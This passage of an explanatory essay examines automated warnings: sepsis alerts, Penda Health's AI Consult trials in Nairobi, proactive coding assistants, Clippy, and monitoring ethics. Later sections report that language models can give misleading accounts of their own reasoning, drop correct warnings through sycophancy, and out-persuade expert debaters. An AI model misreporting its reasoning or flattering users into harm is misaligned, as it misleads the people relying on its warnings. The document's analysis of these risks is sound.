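But clinicians weren't randomly assigned to respond quickly or slowly, so patients whose alerts got a fast response may already have differed from the rest. Suppose there are 1,000 patients with sepsis. Half have obvious symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and half have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians respond quickly to 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones, but a fast response doesn't change anyone's risk. Of the 600 patients who get a fast response, 80 die (13.3%). Of the 400 who get a slow one, 70 die (17.5%). Mortality is more than four percentage points lower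 in the fast group, even though the faster response had no effect.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences such as how ill the patients were, but this helps only with differences the hospital recorded. A quiet ward with experienced nurses might respond faster to alerts and also give better care in general. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if staff rushed to the sickest patients.

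Even if fast responses save lives, the comparison doesn't show how many lives the alert saved, because every patient in it had an alert. Without TREWS, doctors would have noticed some of the same patients anyway, perhaps just as quickly. A randomised trial would compare patients whose clinicians could receive alerts with patients whose clinicians could not, and count everyone in each group, including those whose alerts nobody answered.

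One such trial, in Thailand, used a different machine-learning alert. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, reports that 68% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour in the alert group, compared with about 60% in the standard care group. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment. Only three of the review's 11 studies looked at clinical outcomes in real use, and one of those was a cohort study of TREWS. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the TREWS study a "trial", which could make readers think it was randomised.

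Epic has since replaced its model with version 2, released in November 2022, which learns from each hospital's own data. The first version used the same fixed weights everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The model's area under the curve, which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, was between 0.82 and 0.92. In independent tests of the first version, it ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

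The new model ranks patients better, but the researchers still found a low positive predictive value, a high alert burden and large differences between institutions. Sepsis is uncommon enough that most of the model's alerts can be false.

### Running an alert in silence

Before showing alerts to doctors, a hospital can test the software in silent deployment, also called shadow mode, in which it runs on live patient data and records the alerts it would have given without displaying them. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, recommend this for measuring sensitivity, positive predictive value and the expected number of alerts, and for checking whether the system works less well for some groups of patients. A hospital that had tested Epic's first model this way could have raised the alert threshold or decided not to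 use the model.

Silent testing can't show whether the alerts help, because nobody responds to them. The kidney alert would have looked excellent in silent testing. But silent testing is the best stage at which to measure accuracy, because once doctors respond to a useful alert, they change the events it predicts. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat an infection before it damages the organs, the patient never develops sepsis, and the successful warning may be counted as a false alarm. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that a hospital could mistake this for a decline in the model's performance. They recommend a randomised comparison, where possible, to find out whether the alerts improve care.

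### AI Consult, a second reader in Nairobi

Each alert described so far looks for one kind of problem. Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has built AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to look for almost any mistake in a patient's record. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship and treat everything from coughs to chronic disease.

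The first version, from February 2024, was AI-under-the-loop, meaning that a clinician clicked a button to get advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Clinicians used it in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these cases. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response to the advice.

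The panel considered the advice potentially harmful in 115 cases (7.8%). By the researchers' count, clinicians at least partly followed the advice in 67 of those cases (58%), but followed only 22% of the beneficial advice. One possible reason is that clinicians could often follow harmful advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means changing the plan. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen.

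An earlier audit by Penda's own quality team found no unsafe advice in 100 cases. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful by that team's standards, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, so the rate of harmful advice depends heavily on who judges it.

In January 2025 Penda changed who takes the initiative. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the new version, which is AI-over-the-loop. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model replies with a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

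- Green means no concerns, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and a bell appears that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern, and a message appears that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can acknowledge a red alert and leave the plan unchanged. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives an example of a yellow alert. A clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. The alert flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to do a quick heart check she had not planned. She heard a sound that suggested a heart defect, and a specialist later confirmed the defect.

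Penda had to adjust when warnings appeared and how readily the model gave them. It first tried checking the record when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions gave too many red alerts for incomplete medical histories. Penda made the model more lenient mainly by rewriting its instructions and examples, whereas the designers of an older alert would have changed a numerical threshold. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing kept waiting in case an alert was coming.

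### Fewer errors on paper

Penda tested the new version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Within each of 15 clinics, it randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI Consult, 57 with it and 49 without. Together they handled nearly 40,000 visits. For the clinicians without access, AI Consult ran in shadow mode, so the researchers could see which alerts they would have received.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers the main period, from 1 March. Its error rates are approximate, calculated from the reductions Korom and colleagues report.

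| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **History-taking** | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| **Tests** | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| **Diagnosis** | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| **Treatment** | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

By this measure, AI Consult prevented a treatment error in about one in 14 visits. About half of visits still had a treatment error, although two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

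The raters saw only the written record, so they couldn't distinguish a clinician who asked about a symptom but didn't write it down from one who never asked. Because AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may be better documentation. Better documentation explains less well why the raters also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions in the AI group.

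The median consultation lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits that triggered many checks. In a clinic with a queue, an extra three minutes per patient could mean that others wait longer or leave.

The study did not find a clear benefit for patients. Only about 39% of patients answered follow-up calls about a week after the visit. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Other measures of patients' experience can make bad care look good. Patients who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the drugs.

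Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. Two of the reports concerned patients who died. The first was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without the tool. AI Consult was running in shadow mode and had produced several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. The second was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had the tool but may not have seen its red alerts, because they did not yet appear reliably. The first death shows the ethical problem with hiding alerts from a comparison group, even though nobody knew at the start whether the alerts would help.

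### Getting clinicians to use it

In the first month, the final check was still red in 35–40% of visits with clinicians who had AI Consult, about the same as in the group that couldn't see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic users in each clinic to coach colleagues, and showed clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked against others. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the group without alerts.

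The effect on errors also grew. Treatment errors were 4% lower with AI Consult in the first month, a difference that could have been chance, and 13% lower in the main period. Coaching probably contributed, but Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from that of the software changes.

Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts has a drawback, because they can sometimes clear a red alert by adding a sentence to the notes instead of changing the treatment. When Korom and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the records, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians' ratings showed 13%. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that pass a language model's checks.

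Clinicians may also have learned from the warnings. The share of visits where the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but did not fall in the other group. Such learning would be the opposite of the loss of skill that researchers feared in colonoscopy, but Penda did not test how its clinicians performed after losing access to the AI.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the results. It paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the records. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded raters limit how much this could have distorted the main comparison, but an independent test is still needed.

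### The randomised trial of 2026

A larger test of patient outcomes, funded by the Gates Foundation and sponsored by PATH, a global health non-profit, followed in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, it involved more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics, with clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. Its aim, set out beforehand in PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), was to see whether the tool reduced the number of patients who came back with unresolved problems or needed emergency care.

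The trial did not demonstrate a benefit from the AI. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. An NPR report carried by WEMU instead describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which was also not significant. The decrease may come from an analysis that adjusted for differences between the groups, while the percentages may be unadjusted, but neither account explains why one gives more failures with AI and the other gives fewer.

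Again, reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the AI group's notes and treatment plans higher. Antibiotic prescribing was about the same in both groups, but the AI group's antibiotics cost less. Patients were equally satisfied, and the researchers found no evidence of harm.

The trial was too small to settle the question. If the groups were equal in size, 2.0% and 2.2% correspond to about 96 and 106 patients. A trial of this size could reliably detect a fall from 2.0% to about 1.3%, but probably not a smaller one. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the trial's senior researchers, estimates that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

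Both studies used GPT-4o, and the more capable models released since might give better advice. But OpenAI argued in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) that model performance was no longer the limiting factor. The trial fits that view, since clinicians' plans improved even with GPT-4o.

### Where the benefit gets lost

These systems differ in more than accuracy, and the most accurate of them did not help patients most.

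| | Accuracy | Available action | How it reaches the clinician | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug alerts** | Often correct but already known | Change the order | Interrupts the order | Overrides and drug-related harm |
| **Kidney alert (2021)** | Very high | Often unclear | Appears in the record | No overall benefit in a randomised trial |
| **Epic, version 1** | Low | Antibiotics and fluids | Varies by hospital | Accuracy only |
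| **TREWS** | Moderate to high | Antibiotics and fluids | Staff evaluate each alert in the system | Lower mortality after fast responses, not randomised |
| **AI Consult** | Mostly useful, occasionally harmful | Depends on the error | Checks during the visit, with red alerts interrupting | Fewer errors, but no demonstrated benefit to patients |

Workflow matters even when the right action is clear. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts. The article credits this higher rate partly to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS, but staff also have more reason to respond to a model with fewer false alarms.

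A rough calculation shows how warnings can improve clinicians' decisions without measurably improving patients' outcomes. AI Consult reduced treatment errors by about seven percentage points in the 2025 study. Most patients with coughs and stomach upsets recover whatever the clinician does, so perhaps only one treatment error in 50 leads to a treatment failure. In that case, the seven-point reduction in errors would lower the failure rate by only 0.14 points, from 2.0% to 1.86%. For Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 560 fewer failures, at a cost that WEMU puts at four cents a patient. The trial could not have distinguished this reduction from no effect.

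## What changes when the warning comes from a language model?

A rise in one blood result triggers a kidney alert, while the language model behind AI Consult can flag a missing question or a diagnosis that doesn't fit the symptoms, even if nobody has written a rule for that mistake. A language model can check a contract, a spreadsheet or a computer program in the same way.

A language model also writes the warning, so it can give a reason that fits the case and reply if the person disagrees, while an ordinary alarm gives the same message every time. This gives the person more information than a beep would, but the reason may be false, and the reply may be too persuasive or too accommodating.

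### From watching to speaking

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes Codellaborator, a research tool for programmers that tracks the code, the cursor position and the program's output. Simple rules trigger a call to a language model, GPT-4, when the programmer has been idle for 30 seconds, finishes a block of code, runs the program, pastes several lines, writes a comment or keeps some code selected for 15 seconds. The model then receives the current code and picks a response from a short list, which usually includes staying silent.

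These rules limit when the model can warn. A programmer who types a serious mistake in the middle of a long block gets no message until they finish the block, however good the model is.

The warning threshold is also harder to identify. The expected-utility rule for warnings requires a probability of danger, but Codellaborator's model generates a response directly from the code without outputting one. Designers can tell the model to be more cautious, but they have to count its messages to see how much the instruction changed. They could ask the model for a probability instead, but before relying on it they would need to check that events the model rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time.

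Designers need to decide separately what a message says and when it appears. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 questions that programmers had put to ChatGPT and sorted them into eight types, such as explaining code, adding tests and finding hidden errors. They then listed these types in the instructions for their GPT-4o assistant, which shows up to three one-sentence suggestions that the programmer can expand.

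The assistant waits until the programmer has paused for five seconds, and leaves at least 20 seconds between rounds of suggestions. If the programmer starts typing again before the model has finished, the assistant shows nothing. But if the code fails when it runs, the assistant offers help immediately, because the programmer has already stopped to look at the result.

Both systems adjust to how people respond. When a programmer ignores an offer of help that followed 30 idle seconds, Codellaborator waits 30 seconds longer next time. Chen and colleagues' assistant takes account of which suggestions the programmer has accepted or deleted. But people ignore messages for many reasons. The message may be wrong, or it may be correct but badly timed, already known or unnoticed. If an exhausted nurse dismissed several correct warnings, a system that adjusted in this way could give fewer warnings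 just when the nurse needed them most.

### Lumière and the paperclip

Software that offers unrequested help is much older than language models. Microsoft Research began its Lumière project in 1993, and Horvitz, Breese and colleagues described it in a late-1990s paper, *The Lumière Project*.

The researchers first tested whether human experts could do the job. Volunteers worked on tasks in Excel, believing that an experimental help system was watching. The advice actually came from experts in another room, who watched the volunteers' screens and typed suggestions. The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but often only after some confusion, and they were rarely sure what help would be useful.

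Bad advice caused problems because volunteers took it seriously, even though they knew the system was experimental, and often began trying out the features it described. The experts then thought they had guessed correctly and gave more advice of the same kind. Whether a person follows or ignores a suggestion may therefore be a poor guide to its quality. With practice, the experts gave advice less readily and made it conditional on what the person was trying to do.

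The Excel prototype replaced the experts with a Bayesian network, a model that links possible causes to observable signs through probabilities. Searching through several menus, undoing an action or pausing after a burst of activity counted as evidence about which of roughly 40 problems the user had. The system also estimated the probability that the user wanted help at that moment. If this probability exceeded a threshold the user could adjust, a small window opened with advice.

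If the user ignored the window, it closed with the words "Sorry for the Bother...", according to Horvitz's web page *Lumiere Project*. The system didn't offer help again until its estimate of the likely problem changed. It could also wait until the end of the session to recommend topics to read about later, which avoided interrupting the user.

In January 1997 Microsoft released the Office Assistant, best known for its paperclip character, Clippy. It was based on the Lumière prototype and covered thousands of possible goals. Unlike the prototype, it kept no record of the user's skill, considered only the most recent actions, and didn't use an estimate of whether the user wanted help. According to Horvitz and colleagues, it showed the results of its Bayesian analysis only when the user asked for them. That part of the product was therefore AI-under-the-loop, whereas the prototype had been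 AI-over-the-loop.

Yet people remember Clippy for interrupting them. *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, from SIGCIS, a group for historians of computing, says that experienced users found it condescending and new users tired of seeing the same suggestion repeatedly. Chris Pratley, a Microsoft engineer, said the company had optimised it for first-time use. If both accounts are right, Microsoft kept the interruptions but replaced Lumière's analysis, which was meant to judge whether they were welcome, with something simpler.

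Clippy's manner also mattered. For his thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Stanford student Luke Swartz interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different on-screen characters. He found that people's responses depended partly on how the software labelled the character, what it looked like and whether it followed social etiquette. The thesis called Clippy "almost a textbook case of what not to do" in designing such a character, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*. *Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman and colleagues, 2019) reports that Clippy nonetheless stayed in the product until 2006.

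A language model could probably have given more relevant advice than Clippy, but it might still have repeated itself. To prevent repetition, Chen and colleagues include the earlier conversation each time they ask the model for suggestions.

### Eighteen programmers and an assistant that speaks first

Researchers still disagree about whether an AI "assistant" can speak first. *Standing On The Shoulders Of Paperclips* (Nebel, Speckmann and colleagues, 2026) found that some definitions describe assistants as strictly reactive, while others allow them to be proactive. Experiments that compare reactive and proactive assistants are more informative than the definitions.

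Pu and colleagues had 18 computer science students each write three small Python programs, such as an event scheduler, with up to 30 minutes for each. They used a different version of Codellaborator for each program. One mostly waited for requests, another offered unprompted help, and a third offered unprompted help and showed the AI's cursor and current activity on the screen. The students rated disruption and awareness from 1 to 7.

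| | Mostly on request | Unprompted | Unprompted, with visible activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average time to interpret a response** | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |
| **Perceived disruption** | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| **Awareness of what the AI was doing** | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |

The students understood each response faster when the AI sent it unprompted, perhaps because it concerned what they were already doing. But they didn't finish significantly faster. Some unprompted messages only acknowledged that a block of code was complete, so they may have been quick to read because they contained little useful information.

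Pu and colleagues conclude that the AI was less disruptive when its activity was visible. The students' comments support this, but the difference in their disruption ratings (4.61 against 3.78) was not statistically significant. With only 18 students, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement.

The two proactive versions intervened 398 times. The students engaged with 53% of these interventions, ignored or didn't notice 35%, and found 12% disruptive. Their response depended on timing. They engaged with about 73% of the messages sent after a multi-line change and 67% of those sent after they ran the program, but ignored around half of those sent after they completed a block.

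Idle time was a poor signal. Students said they were often thinking hard during long pauses, which the designers had taken to mean that the programmer was stuck and had attention to spare. Lumière also used pauses as evidence that someone might want help, but combined them with other evidence, such as a search through several menus.

Students wanted help most when something had gone wrong. Debugging accounted for about 26% of their interactions with the AI but only 7% of the disruptions. Many said they preferred to be left alone while writing new code, but that stage accounted for 33% of the disruptions and 38% of the interactions, so by this measure it wasn't an unusually bad time to interrupt.

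### When suggestions come too often

Chen and colleagues ran a larger online experiment with 65 students. Each student spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive assistants. The tasks involved extending a program, such as an online store, or using an unfamiliar software package.

The first proactive assistant only made suggestions, which students could copy into their code. The second could also preview the changes in the code and make them if the student agreed. The third was like the first but waited only five seconds between suggestions and showed up to five at a time.

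| | Suggestions only | Suggestions with preview | Frequent suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Increase in test cases passed, compared with ordinary chat** | 18% | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| **Students who preferred it to ordinary chat** | 90% | 80% | 47% |

All three assistants improved the students' work, but more than half of the students who got frequent suggestions would have preferred the ordinary chat. Several called the suggestions distracting or annoying. An organisation that measured only completed work could therefore choose a setting that its staff would soon switch off.

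The frequent assistant also lacked some of the guidance in the other assistants' instructions, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Students seem to have opened more of its suggestions but copied fewer of them into their code (2.1 per task versus 3.1), though these differences were not statistically significant.

It is less clear that the students did better because the assistant spoke first. The proactive assistants could see the student's code, but the ordinary chat could not, so students using it had to describe the problem or paste in their code. One student called the ordinary chat "pretty useless" because it lacked this context. The proactive assistants also had a button for requesting suggestions, which students pressed about two or three times on average with the first two versions. A fairer test of initiative would compare an assistant that speaks unprompted with one that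 sees the same code but responds only when the student presses the button.

Both experiments used students, short tasks and models that are now old. Newer models would probably make fewer irrelevant suggestions, but their timing might not be better. In the group-chat experiment by Wang and colleagues, models with useful facts still tended to offer them too early.

### Pointing out a mistake or correcting it

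Only a minority of the help in these experiments warned programmers about errors they may not have noticed. The rest included ideas for new features. Students in Chen and colleagues' experiment formally accepted 69 suggestions, of which 18 were about hidden errors, 18 were ideas for new features, and only one explained existing code. This suggests that people value warnings about their mistakes when they can act on them, though the numbers are small and students often used suggestions without formally accepting them.

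The assistants also differed in what they could do to the code. The version that only made suggestions was AI-over-the-loop whenever it offered one unprompted. The preview version could edit the code only after the student approved the change. Codellaborator could insert, delete and replace code on its own initiative, and was AI-on-the-loop when it did. Its results therefore don't show how disruptive a system would be if it could only point out problems.

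Letting the AI correct the code had no clear advantage. The preview version raised the number of tests passed by less than the version that only made suggestions, but the uncertainty in both figures is large enough that chance could explain the gap. Students did use the preview feature, and after opening a suggestion they were much more likely to preview the change than to copy the code themselves.

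An automatic correction may save effort but reduce understanding. In Pu and colleagues' study, half of the students came to rely on the AI to write code while they observed or reviewed. One reported "paying less attention to what exactly was being written". A programmer who accepts a correction may never learn what was wrong, because they don't have to find the faulty line themselves.

Unprompted help that changes the work is already common in commercial software. GitHub Copilot, for instance, suggests the next lines of code as a programmer types, and the programmer can accept or ignore them. Chen and colleagues cite randomised studies in which Copilot made programmers more productive, but Pu and colleagues cite research in which such tools did not consistently outperform older code completion. Copilot's suggestions continue from the cursor, so it can help someone write the next line without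 pointing out a mistake 50 lines earlier.

### How persuasive is a language model?

Unlike a conventional alarm, a language model can argue with someone who ignores it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models and people argue. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

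The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 8.2 points more than members of the public. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

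The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking with the AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person, and talking with a canvasser increased them by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the AI wrote 294 almost immediately. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

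This makes it risky to apply the headline result to warnings. A warning such as "this dose is too high for a child of this weight" contains only one or two claims. Even the restricted AI had more room to persuade, with about six messages of 55 words each, or some 350 words in total. The experiments didn't test one short message on its own, so they don't show how persuasive it would be.

The situations also differ because participants were giving opinions on policy, often with no correct answer to check, whereas a clinician can examine the patient. In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The decline matters less for a warning, which needs to influence someone only until they act.

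The results apply more directly once a person replies to a warning. If a doctor objects and the model answers with several paragraphs of facts, the exchange starts to resemble the experiments. Limiting the length of its answers might reduce the model's advantage, though the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as a well-prepared debater.

Tailoring the warning to the person might also make it more persuasive, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages adapted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only a small effect and the factual richness of the messages mattered more.

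Making warnings more persuasive helps only if they are usually right. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 warnings are correct, and people follow 70% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. With more persuasive wording, they follow 90% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. That means 16 more correct warnings followed and eight more wrong ones, which is probably worthwhile. If only 20 of the 100 warnings are correct, the same wording leads people to follow four more correct warnings and 32 more wrong ones.

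Hackenburg and colleagues give some reason to think that persuasion would raise both figures. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

### A false reason for a warning

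When a smoke alarm goes off by mistake, it gives no reason. A language model can give a detailed and plausible reason for a false alarm, which may make the alarm harder to dismiss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. The paper is mainly about people who oversee AI, but someone who receives a written warning from a model also has to judge its text.

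A false reason can also lead a user to dismiss a correct warning. Suppose a model flags a spreadsheet total as wrong and attributes the error to a missing row, when the real cause is a wrong exchange rate. The user checks the rows, finds none missing and dismisses the warning, so the total stays wrong. If the warning had given no reason, the user might have searched more widely and found the mistake.

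Researchers who score such warnings therefore need to assess the reason given as well as the verdict. In the spreadsheet example, the warning would ordinarily count as a hit because the total was wrong, even though the explanation led the user away from the error.

Asking the model how it reached its conclusion may not solve the problem. According to Mitchell and colleagues, AI agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reasoning that doesn't reflect what drove their actions. A warning is safer if it points to something the person can check independently, such as a line of code or a recorded dose. This also has limits, because the nurses in Morey and colleagues' experiment could see the patients' vital signs and were still misled by the AI's predictions.

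### A model that agrees too easily

A language model may also fail to warn because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models validated users more often than people did when judging the same situations. Users preferred and trusted these models more than less agreeable ones.

This tendency could keep a model from raising a problem when the user's notes sound confident, or it might lead the model to withdraw a warning when the user objects. Suppose a model questions a prescription and the doctor replies that the dose is standard. The model should reconsider if the reply contains new information, but the doctor's confidence alone doesn't change the danger, and a conventional dose alert would still be on the screen. The research on validation doesn't show how often models drop correct warnings, so designers would have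 to test this by having people object to warnings already known to be correct.

Training a language model on users' reactions could make it less likely to warn them. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and people may rate a model more highly for agreeing with them than for pointing out a mistake. The same could happen within a single product if it gives fewer warnings each time a user dismisses one. A system could instead learn from what happened afterwards, such as whether code failed or a patient came back, though this information arrives late and often not at all.

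The models that out-argued champion debaters were following instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues to persuade, using a strategy that earlier research had found effective. Without such instructions, a model may behave quite differently in an argument and give in too easily. The designers of a warning system therefore have to decide how firmly it should hold its position, and test both whether it withdraws correct warnings under pressure and whether it defends wrong ones.

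## Who may be monitored and warned, and who answers for an ignored alert?

A warning seems to respect a person's autonomy, their ability to act on their own reasons, because they can hear it and still do what they had planned. A lane keeping system that turns the wheel overrules the driver until the driver resists, whereas a vibration only gives the driver a reason to steer. An accurate warning may also improve the driver's decision by telling them something they didn't know.

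This argument works best when the system watches, warns and protects the same person who controls its settings. Often, different people hold these roles.

| | Lane departure warning | Fatigue monitoring at work | Chatbot linked to a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who the system watches** | Driver | Lorry driver | Teenager |
| **Who gets the warning** | Driver | Lorry driver, perhaps also a manager | Parent |
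| **Who the warning protects** | Driver and other road users | Lorry driver and other road users | Teenager, sometimes others |
| **Who controls the settings** | Driver | Employer | Parent and the chatbot's provider |

### Muting a warning that protects other people

Many cars let drivers switch off lane departure warning, and it would be hard to object if only the driver bore the risk. But a drifting car can also hit a cyclist, who has no say in the settings.

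Suppose a crash does 50 units of harm, 20 to the driver and 30 to other people. Each warning causes the driver 1 unit of annoyance, and a warned driver always avoids the crash. A driver who counts only their own losses wants a warning when the probability of a crash is above 5% (1 ÷ 20). If everyone's losses count, the threshold is 2% (1 ÷ 50). The driver would therefore prefer no warning when the probability is between 2% and 5%, even though a warning would do more good than harm overall.

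This is a reason to limit muting, as the EU's speed assistance rules do by switching the system back on at the next start, but a weaker reason to forbid it. On a road with faded markings, a steering wheel that vibrates every minute distracts the driver, and everyone nearby may be safer if the driver can turn the vibration off for the rest of the trip.

### Watching a tired worker

A system that warns of a rare danger has to monitor people all the time, so nearly everything it records is harmless. Suppose a haulage firm installs cameras that track its drivers' eyelids and sound an alarm when a driver's eyes start to close. The driver still decides whether to stop and rest, but has no say in being on camera for the whole shift.

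A system can monitor people without keeping a record of them. EU vehicle safety rules require drowsiness warning systems in new vehicles to delete their data immediately after processing and keep it from third parties. A firm could apply the same principle to its own cameras, so that the alarm sounds in the cab and nobody else learns of it.

But if the firm deleted everything, nobody could establish after a crash whether the alarm had sounded, and the firm couldn't discover that one of its night shifts makes everybody drowsy. It could count the alarms for each shift without recording names, but if only one driver works on Tuesday nights, the Tuesday count would still show how many alarms that driver had.

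Consent doesn't settle the matter either, because a driver who refuses the camera may lose the job. The employer also controls much of what makes drivers tired and what happens if they rest. The alarm leaves the decision to the driver, but if the firm docks pay for late deliveries, a driver who follows the alarm's advice can lose money.

### When selecting warnings becomes manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. They distinguish it from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which leaves the person no acceptable alternative. A vibrating steering wheel is not manipulative by this definition, because the driver feels it and knows what it is for.

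The reasons for choosing a warning can still be hidden from the people who receive it. In 2020 the American health records company Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. It admitted taking money from an opioid maker in return for designing alerts meant to increase opioid prescriptions. Doctors could dismiss each alert, but they couldn't see that a drug company had paid for it, so being able to dismiss it did little to protect them from the company's influence.

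Exaggeration is harder to judge, because the designer may be trying to help the person. Suppose a system estimates an 8% chance of a collision but displays "Collision imminent" because drivers respond faster to it. This might prevent crashes, but it also misleads drivers about the risk, which matters if braking is dangerous too, such as when a lorry is close behind. "Brake" would be just as quick to read without making a false claim about the probability.

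Yeung (2017), in *'Hypernudge'*, worries about nudges that adapt to each person. A nudge, as Thaler and Sunstein popularised the term, is a change in how someone presents a choice that predictably affects behaviour without removing options, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. Yeung argues that data-driven systems make nudges much more powerful because they can keep adjusting what each person sees in response to that person's behaviour and to trends across the whole population. They also send data back to whoever designed the choice, who can reuse it for other purposes.

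A warning system that works this way might learn that one driver responds to a mention of children and another to a mention of repair bills. Each driver would then receive slightly different warnings, so a driver who felt pressured would have little to compare their own warnings with.

The best reply is that designers can't avoid influencing people. A system has to have some threshold and some wording, and one that adapts can spare an attentive driver the warnings that a drowsy one needs. This is a good defence of selecting warnings, but not of every kind of adaptation. The condition for a useful warning included m, the chance that the person has missed the danger, and c, the chance that they respond in time. A system that estimates m better gives people fewer warnings about things they already know. One that searches for wording that raises c may exploit their fears, and language models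 are already persuasive enough to make this a practical concern.

A useful test is whether people would still accept the warnings if they knew how the system chose them. Drivers would probably not mind learning that a car warns them more readily when they look sleepy, but doctors would mind learning that a drug company had paid for an alert.

### An alert to somebody else

When a chatbot's provider alerts a parent about a teenager, the parent is free to decide what to do, but the teenager is the one being monitored. The argument from autonomy therefore applies only to the parent.

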